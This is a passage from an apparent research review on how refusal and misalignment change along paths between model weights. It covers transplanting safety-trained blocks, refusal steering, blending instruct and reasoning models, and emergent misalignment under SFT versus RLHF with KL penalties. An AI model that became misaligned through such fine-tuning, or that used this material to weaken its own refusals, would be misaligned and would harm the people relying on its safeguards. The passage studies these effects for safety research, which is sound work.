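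Refusal can also depend on combinations of weights. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied parts of safety-trained models into matching unaligned ones. They chose 30 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the unaligned one answered. In a Llama model, copying the attention weights restored none of the refusals, and copying the MLP weights restored 17 of the 30. In five of the six sequences in which they copied blocks, adding more blocks sometimes reduced refusal. These experiments replaced whole blocks, so their results don't directly predict what happens along a straight line between the two models' weights.

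Changing a model's activations doesn't always reveal a threshold either. In *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026), strengthening a refusal direction made three vision-language models refuse more, and the increase was typically smooth and monotonic. But in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), refusal of unsafe requests rose to a peak and then collapsed, probably because strong steering disrupted the models' processing.

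### Paths between instruction-tuned and reasoning models

In *The Thinking Spectrum*, Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) blended instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of two Qwen3 models. Accuracy and answer length changed slowly at first, then rose rapidly when the reasoning model's share was between 0.6 and 0.7. They sampled this range in steps of 0.01, with 20 repetitions at each step. For the 30B model, most of the gain came between 0.60 and 0.63 on AIME 2024, and between 0.61 and 0.65 on the harder AIME 2025. On HMMT 2025, the hardest of the three tests, accuracy didn't improve much until about 0.69.

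A shared switch to longer reasoning could explain why scores on many problems improve together, with harder problems needing a stronger push. But the jump may depend on the testing conditions, since Wu and colleagues' AIME 2025 scores for the same 4B pair rose more evenly.

The endpoints were also far apart, at 7.9% of the weights' norm for the 4B pair and 3.8% for the 30B pair. The thresholds therefore lie along large updates and don't show that a small update can change behaviour abruptly. Other ways of merging the models, including three arbitrary ones, mostly gave similar trade-offs between accuracy and answer length. But randomly deleting half of the weight differences and rescaling the rest almost destroyed the models' ability to produce language.

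Interpolation most easily produces non-monotonic scores when the two endpoint models perform about equally well. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* proves that average accuracy never falls on the way to the reasoning model if that model is at least as good as the other on every question and departures from linear interpolation are small compared with the average gap between the models. In Wu and colleagues' tests, that gap was 34 points on AIME 2025 but 3 on IFEval, where the score dipped partway between the models.

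Accuracy can also be higher partway along a path than at either end. Lan and colleagues found that some blends were more accurate than the reasoning model and used fewer tokens. *BUMP* (2026) interpolated between separately trained image classifiers with aligned hidden units and found narrow accuracy peaks near both endpoints.

### How far this applies to RLHF

The emergent misalignment experiments above used SFT on narrow data, without the on-policy sampling and KL penalty that restrain RLHF. Kaczér and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to SFT suppressed emergent misalignment, even though the penalty measured divergence only on the training data. The penalty also made the model worse at learning an arithmetic task that required unfamiliar behaviour.

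This is a good reason not to predict RLHF's effects from rank-one misalignment, but it doesn't rule out abrupt changes. Kaczér and colleagues note that RL can also cause emergent misalignment, and that even a little further training without the penalty can bring misalignment back.

The protection from a KL penalty also depends on how small it keeps the divergence. At 0.02 nats per answer, Pinsker's inequality limits any change in a behaviour's probability to 10 percentage points. At 2 nats, it sets no limit, and WARP's policies moved by tens of nats. Raising the share of misaligned answers from 0.01% to 10% can take a divergence of as little as 0.6 nats.

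Token flips are as relevant to RL as to SFT. RLVR mostly reranks tokens that were already likely, which can change a greedy answer while adding little KL divergence. WARP's smooth reward curves are averages over many prompts, so individual prompts could still switch abruptly. Testing for these switches would require scaling an RLHF update in fine steps and recording the greedy answer and sampled probabilities for each prompt.
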